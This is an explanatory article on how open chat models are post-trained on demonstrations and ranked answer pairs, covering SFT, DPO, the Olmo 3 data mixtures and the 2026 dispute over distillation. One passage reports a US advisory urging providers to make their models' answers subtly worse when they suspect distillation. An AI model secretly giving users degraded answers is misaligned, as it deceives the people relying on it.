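# How open chat models are trained on selected and ranked responses

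## Why a model trained on web text needs further training on answers

A chat model is a language model that replies to questions and carries out instructions in conversation. To build one, developers first train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. This produces a base model. Then, in post-training, they train the base model further on answers to the kinds of requests users make. Some of these answers are examples for the model to imitate, and others come in pairs with the better one marked. The choice of answers affects how capable the finished model is, how it talks and what it refuses to do. Outsiders can study that effect best in open chat models, whose weights, or parameters (the learned numbers that make up the network), anyone can download.

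Training on web text does not specifically teach a model to answer questions. In an example from Lambert's (2025) post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, as a page of quiz questions would. A chat model replies that the capital is Paris.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows several outputs from GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model from OpenAI. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. Given some code and a question about the purpose of one list in it, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. The researchers hand-picked these prompts, and they report that GPT-3 did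 answer the code question about half the time. So the base model could often do the task, but it did not do it reliably when asked.

### Imitating an answer

The simplest remedy is to collect prompts with good answers attached and train the model to produce those answers. A prompt with one answer to imitate is a demonstration, and training on demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Software first lays out the conversation as a single string of tokens, with special markers where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of $n$ tokens, training then adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

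$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and the term inside the logarithm is the probability it gives to the $t$-th token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the sum, compared with about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9.

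Base-model training and SFT use the same kind of loss, but base-model training sums it over every token of a document, while SFT sums it over the answer alone. The model still sees the prompt as context, but developers mask the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so training does not push the model towards writing users' questions. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) separates two lessons that SFT could teach. The first is to treat the user's text as an instruction, so that the model answers a request for a tiramisu recipe rather than continuing with a request for a cake recipe. The second is what a desirable answer looks like.

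Masking the prompt is still the usual practice, but it may not be the best one. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes training on the instruction as well. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) tested the whole range between these two approaches. They tried 35 combinations of weights on prompt and answer tokens with five base models and three sets of demonstrations, for 525 training runs in total. Standard masking never gave the best average score. The best setting beat it by a relative 6.55% on average, with gains from under 1% to about 20%. Some of that gain is luck, because the best of 35 settings, picked after the scores are known, will tend to beat any fixed setting by chance.

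With the prompt masked, SFT trains the model only on the words of the chosen answers and treats every word as correct. If a demonstration contains a padded opening sentence or a wrong date, SFT trains the model to reproduce it just as it does the useful parts.

### Choosing between two answers

A demonstration doesn't show the model what a bad answer looks like, and someone has to be able to write a good one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparisons are often easier to collect. A rater, who may be a person or another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. This produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$.

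To train on such marks, developers need some account of how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden score $r$ and makes the rater's choice depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The model allows for raters who make mistakes or disagree, but it assumes that their choices on each prompt reflect a single scale of quality.

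The older method learns those scores outright. Developers take a language model, usually the one they have just fine-tuned, and replace its output layer with one that yields a single number. They train this reward model, $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

so that it scores chosen answers above rejected ones. The chat model then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its weak point is that the reward model is only accurate on text similar to what it has seen. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the chat model from before this stage. A number called $\beta$ sets the size of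 the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method in the paper by Rafailov and colleagues, aims at the same goal without a separate reward model and without fresh answers during training. In the ideal solution to the score-minus-penalty problem, an answer's score depends on how far the model's probability for it has moved from the reference model's, so the model's own probabilities can stand in for the score. Putting them into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one pair:

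$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_c)-\beta\log\rho(y_r)\big),\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a whole answer (the product of its token probabilities), and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same answer. The two models are identical at the start, so the ratio $\rho$ equals 1 for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, the same as for a 50/50 guess.

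Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta=1$, the formula now gives the chosen answer an 80% chance of winning, so moving the probabilities further apart gains little. With $\beta=0.1$, the same shift gives only 53%, so training keeps moving them apart. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the reference.

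Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is largest for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order and smaller for pairs it already separates widely. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. They tested models of up to six billion parameters. In one summarization test described in Türkoğlu's *Large Language Models* (2026), with a model as judge, DPO had a win rate of about 61% and PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, had 57%.

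In DPO as first described, the reference model writes both answers in a pair. Developers often reuse public collections of pairs written by other models instead. DPO can run on answers from any source because its loss only requires the text of the two answers.

### From InstructGPT to the current order of stages

Training on demonstrations and then on rankings became standard with InstructGPT, the set of models that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained from GPT-3. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the contractors. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairs of answers. A reward model trained on these pairs scored the chat model's answers to 31,000 prompts during reinforcement learning.

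On prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training, contractors preferred the outputs of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. Some of that lead came from the prompt format, since they chose InstructGPT only 71% of the time when the researchers put worked examples before each prompt to get GPT-3 to follow instructions. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, had much the same preferences. Any two of the training contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time.

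The paper also includes an early comparison of sources of demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two public collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0, using roughly a million examples from each. On customers' prompts, both models did slightly worse than GPT-3 fine-tuned on about 13,000 in-house demonstrations. The test favoured the in-house data, whose prompts came largely from the service those customers used. Even so, having far more examples did not make up for the public collections' less suitable answers.

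This further training took little computation compared with training the base model. Ouyang and colleagues report that the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself (a petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day). OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) takes the small share as a sign that the process mostly "unlocks" abilities already in the base model. Lambert holds a similar view and cites a small open model, OLMoE, whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 with new post-training on a mostly unchanged base. But he thinks the view fits light post-training better than the heavy reinforcement learning now common in the most advanced models. That seems right, since "unlocking" is a much less obvious description of weeks of practice on mathematics than of training on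 a few thousand demonstrations.

The choices behind the data also affected how InstructGPT answered. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that this hedging came from their guidelines, which told contractors to reward epistemic humility. Contractors may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may then have learned that preference. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered theories, probably because few training prompts contained a false premise.

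Developers of open models have kept the order and added a stage. *Olmo 3*, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, is a well-documented case, set out by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025). The usual sequence runs as follows:

1. Base training takes plain text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens of it in the main phase for Olmo 3.
2. SFT takes demonstrations. Lambert puts the number at about a million in Tülu 3, an influential open recipe of 2024 from the same institute.
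3. Preference training takes pairs, now often with DPO in place of a reward model.
4. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards takes prompts and a way to check the result, such as the known solution to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program. The model writes its own answers, and those that pass become more likely.

Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the third stage, DPO, still helps when the fourth, reinforcement learning, follows it. They used a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. SFT alone averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks. Adding only reinforcement learning gave 71.9, adding only DPO gave 72.7, and adding DPO and then reinforcement learning gave 74.1. These are single runs a point or two apart, so they support the usual order but don't settle whether it is best.

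Some models don't follow this sequence. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through reinforcement learning, then a second round of SFT on about 800,000 filtered examples, many of them its own outputs, and then more reinforcement learning. In 2026 several large developers began training separate specialist models and using them all as teachers for one final model. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists. Base models and chat models have also become less distinct. The Olmo 3 team mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base training, so a current base model has been trained on many more answers than GPT-3 was.

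### Which models outsiders can study, and what they measure

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Qwen 3, Gemma 3 or Llama 3 and test how it behaves. Its developers don't have to say which answers it learned from, and Qwen 3's developers didn't release the base model for the 32-billion-parameter version either. Developers of fully open models release much more. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists what was released for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3: the weights, the full training data, the code, the training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

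That material lets other people rerun a stage and change one thing in it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports such a rerun on a small OLMo 2 model. The researchers used the institute's own scripts and matched the settings of its logged DPO run, including the 2,905 steps. From the records, they also found that the institute's SFT run had summed the loss while theirs averaged it, a difference that outsiders could not have noticed with an open-weight model.

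Most of the evidence about response data comes from a few model families: Olmo and its relatives, Apertus, Marin and K2. The largest of these models have around 70 billion parameters, and many experiments use models with 7 billion or fewer. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not published their full training process, so researchers mostly have to infer whether findings from small open models apply to those systems.

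Researchers score the results in five main ways:

- Exam-style benchmarks pose questions with known answers; MMLU, for instance, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
- Instruction-following tests such as IFEval set requirements that a program can check, such as a limit on length.
- Win rates come from a model judge, which has biases of its own, picking the better of two answers; AlpacaEval does this for 805 prompts.
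- User votes come from sites such as Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models.
- Refusal tests count how often a model declines harmful requests and, in the more careful versions, how often it also declines harmless ones that resemble them.

Some of these measures can improve while others get worse. The table gives scores from Ettinger and colleagues for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct after each stage of post-training. Higher is better in every row. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition.

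| Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| AIME 2025 (exam) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Preference training raised the win rate by 27 points and the MMLU score by three, while the safety score fell by three. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled the mathematics score but lowered the win rate by ten points. The fall in safety may be specific to this model, since the 7-billion-parameter version's safety score rose slightly after DPO and dropped only after reinforcement learning. Because each stage changes both the training method and the data, figures like these cannot show how much of any change came from the answers themselves. Researchers can measure that only by keeping the method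 fixed and changing the answers.

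## The published record of demonstration data: whose answers were imitated and why

Developers of open chat models usually publish some account of where their demonstrations came from, in a paper, technical report or dataset card (the description posted with a downloadable dataset). These accounts are good evidence of what developers chose and the reasons they gave, but weaker evidence that a choice helped, because developers seldom train the same model on the data they passed over.

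OpenAI paid contractors to write demonstrations for InstructGPT. Since 2023 most open developers have had another model write the answers, which costs far less. In this practice, which developers call distillation, the teacher model supplies the answers and the student model learns from them.

### The first open sets

In March 2023 a group at Stanford University released Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's base model LLaMA. The group started with 175 tasks written by people and had text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, write more instructions in the same style and then answer them. This produced 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500. But the instructions were a model's variations on 175 examples, so they covered only part of what users ask for.

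Vicuna, which researchers from Berkeley and several other universities released the same month, instead used about 70,000 real conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. These conversations ran over several turns and contained questions that somebody had wanted answered, but people had posted them to show to others. The Vicuna team did not publish the collection.

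UltraChat, released by Tsinghua University later in 2023, was made without human users. One copy of ChatGPT wrote the user's messages and another wrote the replies, producing about 1.5 million dialogues. The answers in all three datasets therefore came from OpenAI's models, and the datasets' developers had few ways to check whether an answer was right.

### Mixtures built around skills

By late 2024 the leading open recipes combined many sources. For *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) first listed the skills in which open models lagged behind closed ones, such as mathematics, programming and following exact instructions, and then looked for data to suit each. The SFT mixture has about 939,000 examples. Some come from public datasets. The team generated others by giving a model a short description of an imaginary person and asking for a problem suited to that person. Using many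 different descriptions makes the problems more varied, which helps avoid the sameness that limited Alpaca.

The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model averaged 65.1 on the team's benchmarks, against 62.9 for Meta's own chat model. At 70 billion parameters the scores were 76.2 and 74.1. At each size, both models were built on the same base, so the difference came from post-training, but that included preference training and reinforcement learning as well as the demonstrations. The comparison favours Tülu 3 because the team used these same benchmarks to guide its choices.

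Other developers then reused parts of this data. About 255,000 of the persona-based mathematics and Python examples went into the training data for Olmo 3. NVIDIA's Nemotron post-training sets, which combine prompts from many public sources with answers from open-weight models, are now also commonly used. Developers thus build current mixtures largely from earlier collections, often keeping the prompts but replacing the answers.

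### How the Olmo 3 team built Dolci

The SFT data for Olmo 3 show this process in unusual detail. Ettinger and colleagues built two datasets, each with more than two million examples. Dolci Think is for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and Dolci Instruct is for models that answer directly.

For Dolci Think, the team first gathered prompts. It took chat prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, and from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. Most of the mathematics and all of the science came from OpenThoughts3, an open collection of reasoning examples. For exact instructions, the team took prompts from Tülu 3 and added requirements that a program can check. It also reused Tülu 3's safety prompts.

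Open-weight models then wrote the reasoning and the answers. The table shows the main parts of the set used for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Kind of prompt | Examples | Model that wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (OpenThoughts3) | 753,000 | QwQ-32B |
| Code (OpenThoughts3 and a new Python set) | 556,000 | QwQ-32B |
| Exact instructions | 359,000 | QwQ-32B |
| Science | 99,000 | QwQ-32B |
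| Multilingual prompts and tables | 104,000 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Chat | 90,000 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Safety | 90,000 | DeepSeek R1 |

Another 218,000 examples of mathematics and code come from SYNTHETIC-2, a collection with verified answers, and from one of the Nemotron sets.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, therefore wrote about 78% of the answers. This limits how open Olmo 3 is, because although anyone can read the answers it learned from, Alibaba has not published the data that QwQ-32B learned from.

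The Olmo team used QwQ-32B partly because it had written the original answers in OpenThoughts3. They had it finish the answers that had run into a limit of 16,000 tokens, this time allowing 32,000. Stronger models existed, but Lambert says in *How distillation is used today* that both the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams have had great difficulty switching to the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising one. Providers of closed models also generally hide the full reasoning from users, which pushes developers who want demonstrations of reasoning towards open-weight teachers, whatever the terms of use.

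The 753,000 mathematics examples cover about 50,000 problems, because OpenThoughts3 has 16 different answers to each problem and the team kept them all. For the new Python set, the team had QwQ-32B write up to 16 answers to each problem, had GPT-4.1 write test cases, and kept the answers that passed. It also used a program to check every answer to an exact instruction. Chat answers have no such test, so the team relied much more on the teacher for those.

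The team removed examples with non-commercial or unclear licences, unfinished reasoning or too much repetition. It also removed reasoning that contained many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values, which a model could pick up from its teacher along with skills. A classifier sorted the examples by topic, and the team removed or reduced the number of those of little use to a text model, such as requests to generate images and the many greetings.

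Another filter searched for mentions of other developers. Lambert explains that models trained to predict a teacher's words pick up phrases that appear often, which is why some Chinese models call themselves Claude. Before training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, the team removed more answers that mentioned other developers, along with some irrelevant prompts, which shrank the set by about 14,500 examples. The set also included 290 examples about Olmo's own identity.

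If a benchmark question is in the training data, a good score may only show that the model memorised the answer. To remove such questions, the team compared every training example with every test question, looking for shared runs of eight tokens. A 20-token question contains 13 such runs, and a training example counted as a match if it contained seven or more of them. The team made exceptions for stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols, which match by accident. A reworded test question would still get through, because it shares few exact runs with the original.

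The team ran small trials to choose which data to include in the mix. It trained a model on 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, which averaged 39.2 over nine benchmarks, then repeated the run with up to 100,000 examples of one other kind added each time. Adding persona-based instructions raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered the score on HumanEval+, a programming test, from 35.4 to 25.0. Adding chat prompts raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 19.0 to 38.5. Adding SYNTHETIC-2 gave the highest average, 47.3.

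The team kept at least part of every set it tried because each generally helped on at least one benchmark. This standard is lenient, since with nine benchmarks even a useless set will often improve a score by chance. When the team replaced the code in the base set with Nemotron's code, the average fell to 34.5, and only the score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose. The final mixture still has about 114,000 Nemotron examples. The trials also used a checkpoint of the older OLMo 2. Every addition made the training set larger, so some of the gains may reflect more training rather than better data.

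Dolci Instruct followed the same steps with different teachers. Its examples don't need reasoning, so the team deleted it from those that had it. The team also replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. The set includes about 228,000 examples of using tools such as a search engine. In most of these, OpenAI models wrote the user's request, the tool's output and the assistant's replies, much as ChatGPT had written both sides of the conversations in UltraChat. Only about 29,000 record a model working with real tools. The simulated examples cover 42,600 different functions, compared with 11 for the real ones, but the real ones more often need several steps to answer a request.

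Dolci Instruct still includes some older sources. About 4% of it is FLAN, the collection of academic tasks that had done poorly against OpenAI's in-house demonstrations in 2022. In the trials, FLAN raised the average benchmark score from 29.0 to 30.3. Safety data lowered the average to 27.0 and the HumanEval+ score from 23.2 to 14.0, but the team kept about 110,000 safety examples. None of the eight benchmarks in that trial measured refusals, so the average could not show whether the safety data improved them.

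The team also found that training the Instruct model on Dolci Think first helped. An intermediate 7-billion-parameter version averaged 47.8 with this extra step and 44.5 without it, and its answers stayed short. QwQ-32B's long chains of reasoning therefore also shaped Olmo 3 Instruct, although the finished model doesn't produce any.

### A smaller selection

In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, started with more than ten million Chinese and English demonstrations for a model with 1.9 billion parameters and kept fewer than 100,000. They clustered similar examples, selected across the clusters for variety, and used a reward model's scores to pick good answers. After a first round of training, they identified the types of instruction the model handled badly and wrote new data for them.

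Applying only a high score threshold to a large pool could leave thousands of near-identical answers to one kind of question. Clustering reduces that repetition, but on its own it could keep a poor answer to a rare question. Scoring also carries a risk, because the selected answers will reflect any bias in the reward model, such as one toward longer answers or a certain tone.

The report doesn't compare the selected set with the full pool or with a random sample of the same size, so it can't show how much the selection helped. The figure of 100,000 also understates how many answers the model was trained on, because Li and colleagues had already put some instruction data into the last 400 billion tokens of base training. A version trained without that data averaged 50.6 on general benchmarks, compared with 64.9 for the released base model. The model may already have learned much of what a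 larger SFT set might have taught it.

### Terms, licences and consent

Law and contracts have influenced these choices since Alpaca, which the Stanford group restricted to academic research. LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, and OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' outputs to build competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, still have such restrictions. OpenAI's terms allow some exceptions and Anthropic's require permission, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

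Several open-weight developers let others train models on their models' outputs, which the closed developers forbid. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allows training on its outputs, and Alibaba released QwQ-32B under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta allows developers to train other models on Llama 3.1's outputs, but requires the resulting model's name to begin with "Llama".

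The difference matters to companies as well as to academic groups. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes how Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used outputs from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to start the supervised fine-tuning of its own model, Inkling. Sequoia complains that American developers can lawfully learn from Chinese models but not from the best American ones.

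Some developers have trained on answers from services whose terms restrict it. Dolci Instruct contains many answers from GPT-4.1, even though its team was strict about the licences of the datasets it used. A permissive dataset licence does not remove restrictions in the terms of the service that produced the answers. Lambert, who worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that American academics and open developers used to worry a great deal about such terms. He writes that the worry faded later in 2024 and that no provider has taken action against a smaller developer.

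Users' consent is another constraint, and practice has improved since ShareGPT. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for explicit permission to collect and publish their conversations. For web-search prompts, Ettinger and colleagues used questions that users had agreed to release. Users can give permission for what they wrote, but they can't waive the provider's restrictions on the model's answers, which gives developers another reason to keep the prompts and have a different model answer them.

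### The 2026 dispute over distillation

In 2026, governments began to dispute whose answers a developer may use. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot (the developer of the Kimi models) and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests focused on programming, reasoning and tool use. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce demonstrations like those in Dolci Think.

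The NSA, CISA and FBI followed in September with a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in addition to the three companies Anthropic had named, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Anthropic published much larger figures the same month. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* that they came to nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, with 151 million attributed to Alibaba between May and July.

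Anthropic argues for restriction on grounds of safety and national security. It says a model trained on extracted answers is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against helping with dangers such as biological weapons, and that releasing such a model openly spreads the risk. It also argues that distillation undermines American limits on chip exports, because it lets Chinese developers gain abilities with less computing power than they would otherwise need. The agencies add that distillation saves the companies time and money. Among other measures, they advise American providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. A developer who relies on a closed teacher may therefore be training on answers that the provider has deliberately made worse.

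The Chinese government rejects the accusation. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called distillation a neutral technique used around the world, including by American companies, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The two sides differ little on the technique itself, since Anthropic and the American agencies both describe it as legitimate. Anthropic objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms. These objections would not apply to a developer who trained on R1's answers under DeepSeek's licence, even though the training would be the same.

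Lambert considers Anthropic's concern fair but objects on practical grounds. He thinks providers can hardly prevent distillation while they sell access to their models, and that restricting chips would have far more effect.

The most disputed point is how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 documents, which show that Chinese developers use it. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. Such documents do not establish how much distillation improved the models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation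 the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the official disclosures also do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

In February Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. But he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That was enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably, compared with about 20 billion tokens in an Olmo 3 SFT set. On the same assumption, Anthropic's September figure would be two to five trillion tokens, which makes it harder to argue that the quantities are small. However, developers often use a closed model to clean up or rewrite existing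 data and keep only a fraction of its output, so raw volume is a poor measure of how much reaches the student model.

Lambert also argues that, regardless of volume, demonstrations from a strong teacher help most at the start, when a model moves into an area where its developer has little data of its own. The developer then spends a long time generating and filtering more data and running reinforcement learning, and the model has to learn mostly from its own attempts. As reinforcement learning has grown, the share of performance that comes from imitation has shrunk. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly concludes that outputs from leading models are an efficient way to start off reasoning but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. An article on Just Security, by contrast, argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not rest on engineering alone. Both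 views can be true, since a good start can save a developer a lot of money without accounting for most of the final performance.

The agencies state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks the timing makes it likely that Fable 5 had no effect on that model. The agencies may have evidence that they can't publish, but their dates call for some caution. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, neither of which was on sale until August 2025 or later.

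An effective ban would show how much these companies depend on answers from American models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the setback would be temporary, and worse for independent laboratories than for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, one of the large companies, barred its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result.

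## The published record of preference data: how the better and worse answers were picked

A preference pair needs a good answer to a prompt, as a demonstration does, and also a worse one. Developers have changed their minds about how much worse the second answer should be. Their published accounts usually explain who wrote the answers, who compared them and which two the developers kept.

Four datasets from 2023 to 2025 show how the practice changed: OpenAssistant, UltraFeedback, the Tülu 3 mixture and Dolci. An invented example makes the differences easier to follow. Suppose a user writes, "Explain in two sentences why the sky is blue," and there are four answers:

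- a short answer, which correctly explains in two sentences that air scatters blue light more than red;
- a long answer, which gives the same correct explanation but takes a full page;
- an admission, which consists of the words "I don't know";
- a wrong answer, which claims in two sentences that the sky reflects the sea.

### OpenAssistant: volunteers write and rank the answers

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that more than 13,500 volunteers built through a website. It contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 ratings of their quality. People wrote all but 8,576 of the messages. The organisers banned anyone they caught pasting in answers from ChatGPT, though they accept that some of these answers probably got through.

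Each conversation in the dataset is a tree. One volunteer writes an opening prompt, several others write alternative replies to it, and more volunteers write the user's follow-ups to those replies. For the sky question, four people might each have written one of the four answers. Other volunteers would then have read the answers side by side and ranked them.

Under the guidelines, these volunteers were supposed to put accuracy and helpfulness first and not rank replies by length. They were supposed to mark down a reply if unnecessary detail buried the information the user wanted, and to rank a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct one but above a wrong one. Volunteers who followed these rules would rank the short answer first, the long answer second, the admission third and the wrong answer last.

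People disagree, so the project collected three rankings and merged them using Tideman's method, a voting procedure. For every pair of replies, software counts how many volunteers preferred each one. It then accepts these results in order, starting with the most one-sided, and skips any that contradict those already accepted. Suppose all three volunteers rank a wrong answer last, and two of them prefer a short answer to a long one. The software first accepts the two 3–0 results against the wrong answer, then the 2–1 result for the short answer over the long one.

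The merged ranking of the four answers about the sky would give six pairs. Kilcher and colleagues used such pairs to train a reward model and then ran reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT. The merged ranking doesn't record how close each vote was, so a 2–1 preference counts as much as a unanimous one.

These volunteers ranked replies written by people, whereas OpenAI's contractors had ranked answers written by the model in training. The project used the volunteers' rankings because it was already collecting them to filter out spam and check quality. Of two OpenAssistant models with 30 billion parameters, the one trained with reinforcement learning rated higher in a chat contest scored by a model judge (1,068 against 979) but scored lower on a programming test (0.15 against 0.20). The researchers suspect that ranking people's replies partly explains why their gains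 were less consistent than OpenAI's. This is plausible because a reward model trained on human writing may score a chat model's writing inaccurately.

The volunteers were also an unusual group of raters. About 89% were men, the median age was 26, and a few very active people contributed a large share of the data. Relying on volunteers also made the dataset hard to finish, because writing opening prompts was popular but writing good replies took research. Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 never got beyond the opening prompt and only 10,968 were complete.

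### UltraFeedback and Zephyr: a model scores the answers

UltraFeedback, also from 2023, has about 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four models, such as Claude, Falcon and Llama. GPT-4 rated every answer on criteria including instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness.

DPO needs a chosen and a rejected answer, so it can't train on such scores directly. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes how a group at the company Hugging Face turned UltraFeedback's scores into pairs to train Zephyr, a chat model with seven billion parameters. The answer with the highest average score became the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one.

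Suppose the short answer about the sky averages 5 out of 5, the long one 4, the admission 3 and the wrong answer 2.25. The short answer is then always chosen, and each of the other three has a one-in-three chance of being the rejected answer. The quality gap, or the difference in score between the chosen and rejected answers, averages 1.9 points under this rule. Always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer would widen it to 2.75.

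Tunstall and colleagues preferred a random pick because it gave more varied pairs and made the training task harder. In the example, the harder pair is the short answer and the long one, because a model has to take the two-sentence limit into account to prefer the short one. It doesn't need the limit to prefer the short answer to the wrong one, since both obey it.

Four scored answers can make six pairs, but the rule keeps only one. Lambert and colleagues later tested whether keeping more pairs helps, using UltraFeedback and an early Tülu 3 model. They increased the number of pairs from 64,000 to 180,000 and then to 383,000, which is nearly all six for every prompt. The average benchmark score stayed about the same, and scores on a few tests fell slightly. In their other experiments, adding pairs with new prompts helped, so they concluded that finding new prompts is more worthwhile.

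Some of UltraFeedback's prompts came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Zephyr, which was trained on UltraFeedback, scored 57.4 on TruthfulQA, the highest of the 7-billion-parameter models in its comparison, but some of that score may come from training on the test's own questions. The Tülu 3 team later used a version of UltraFeedback without those prompts.

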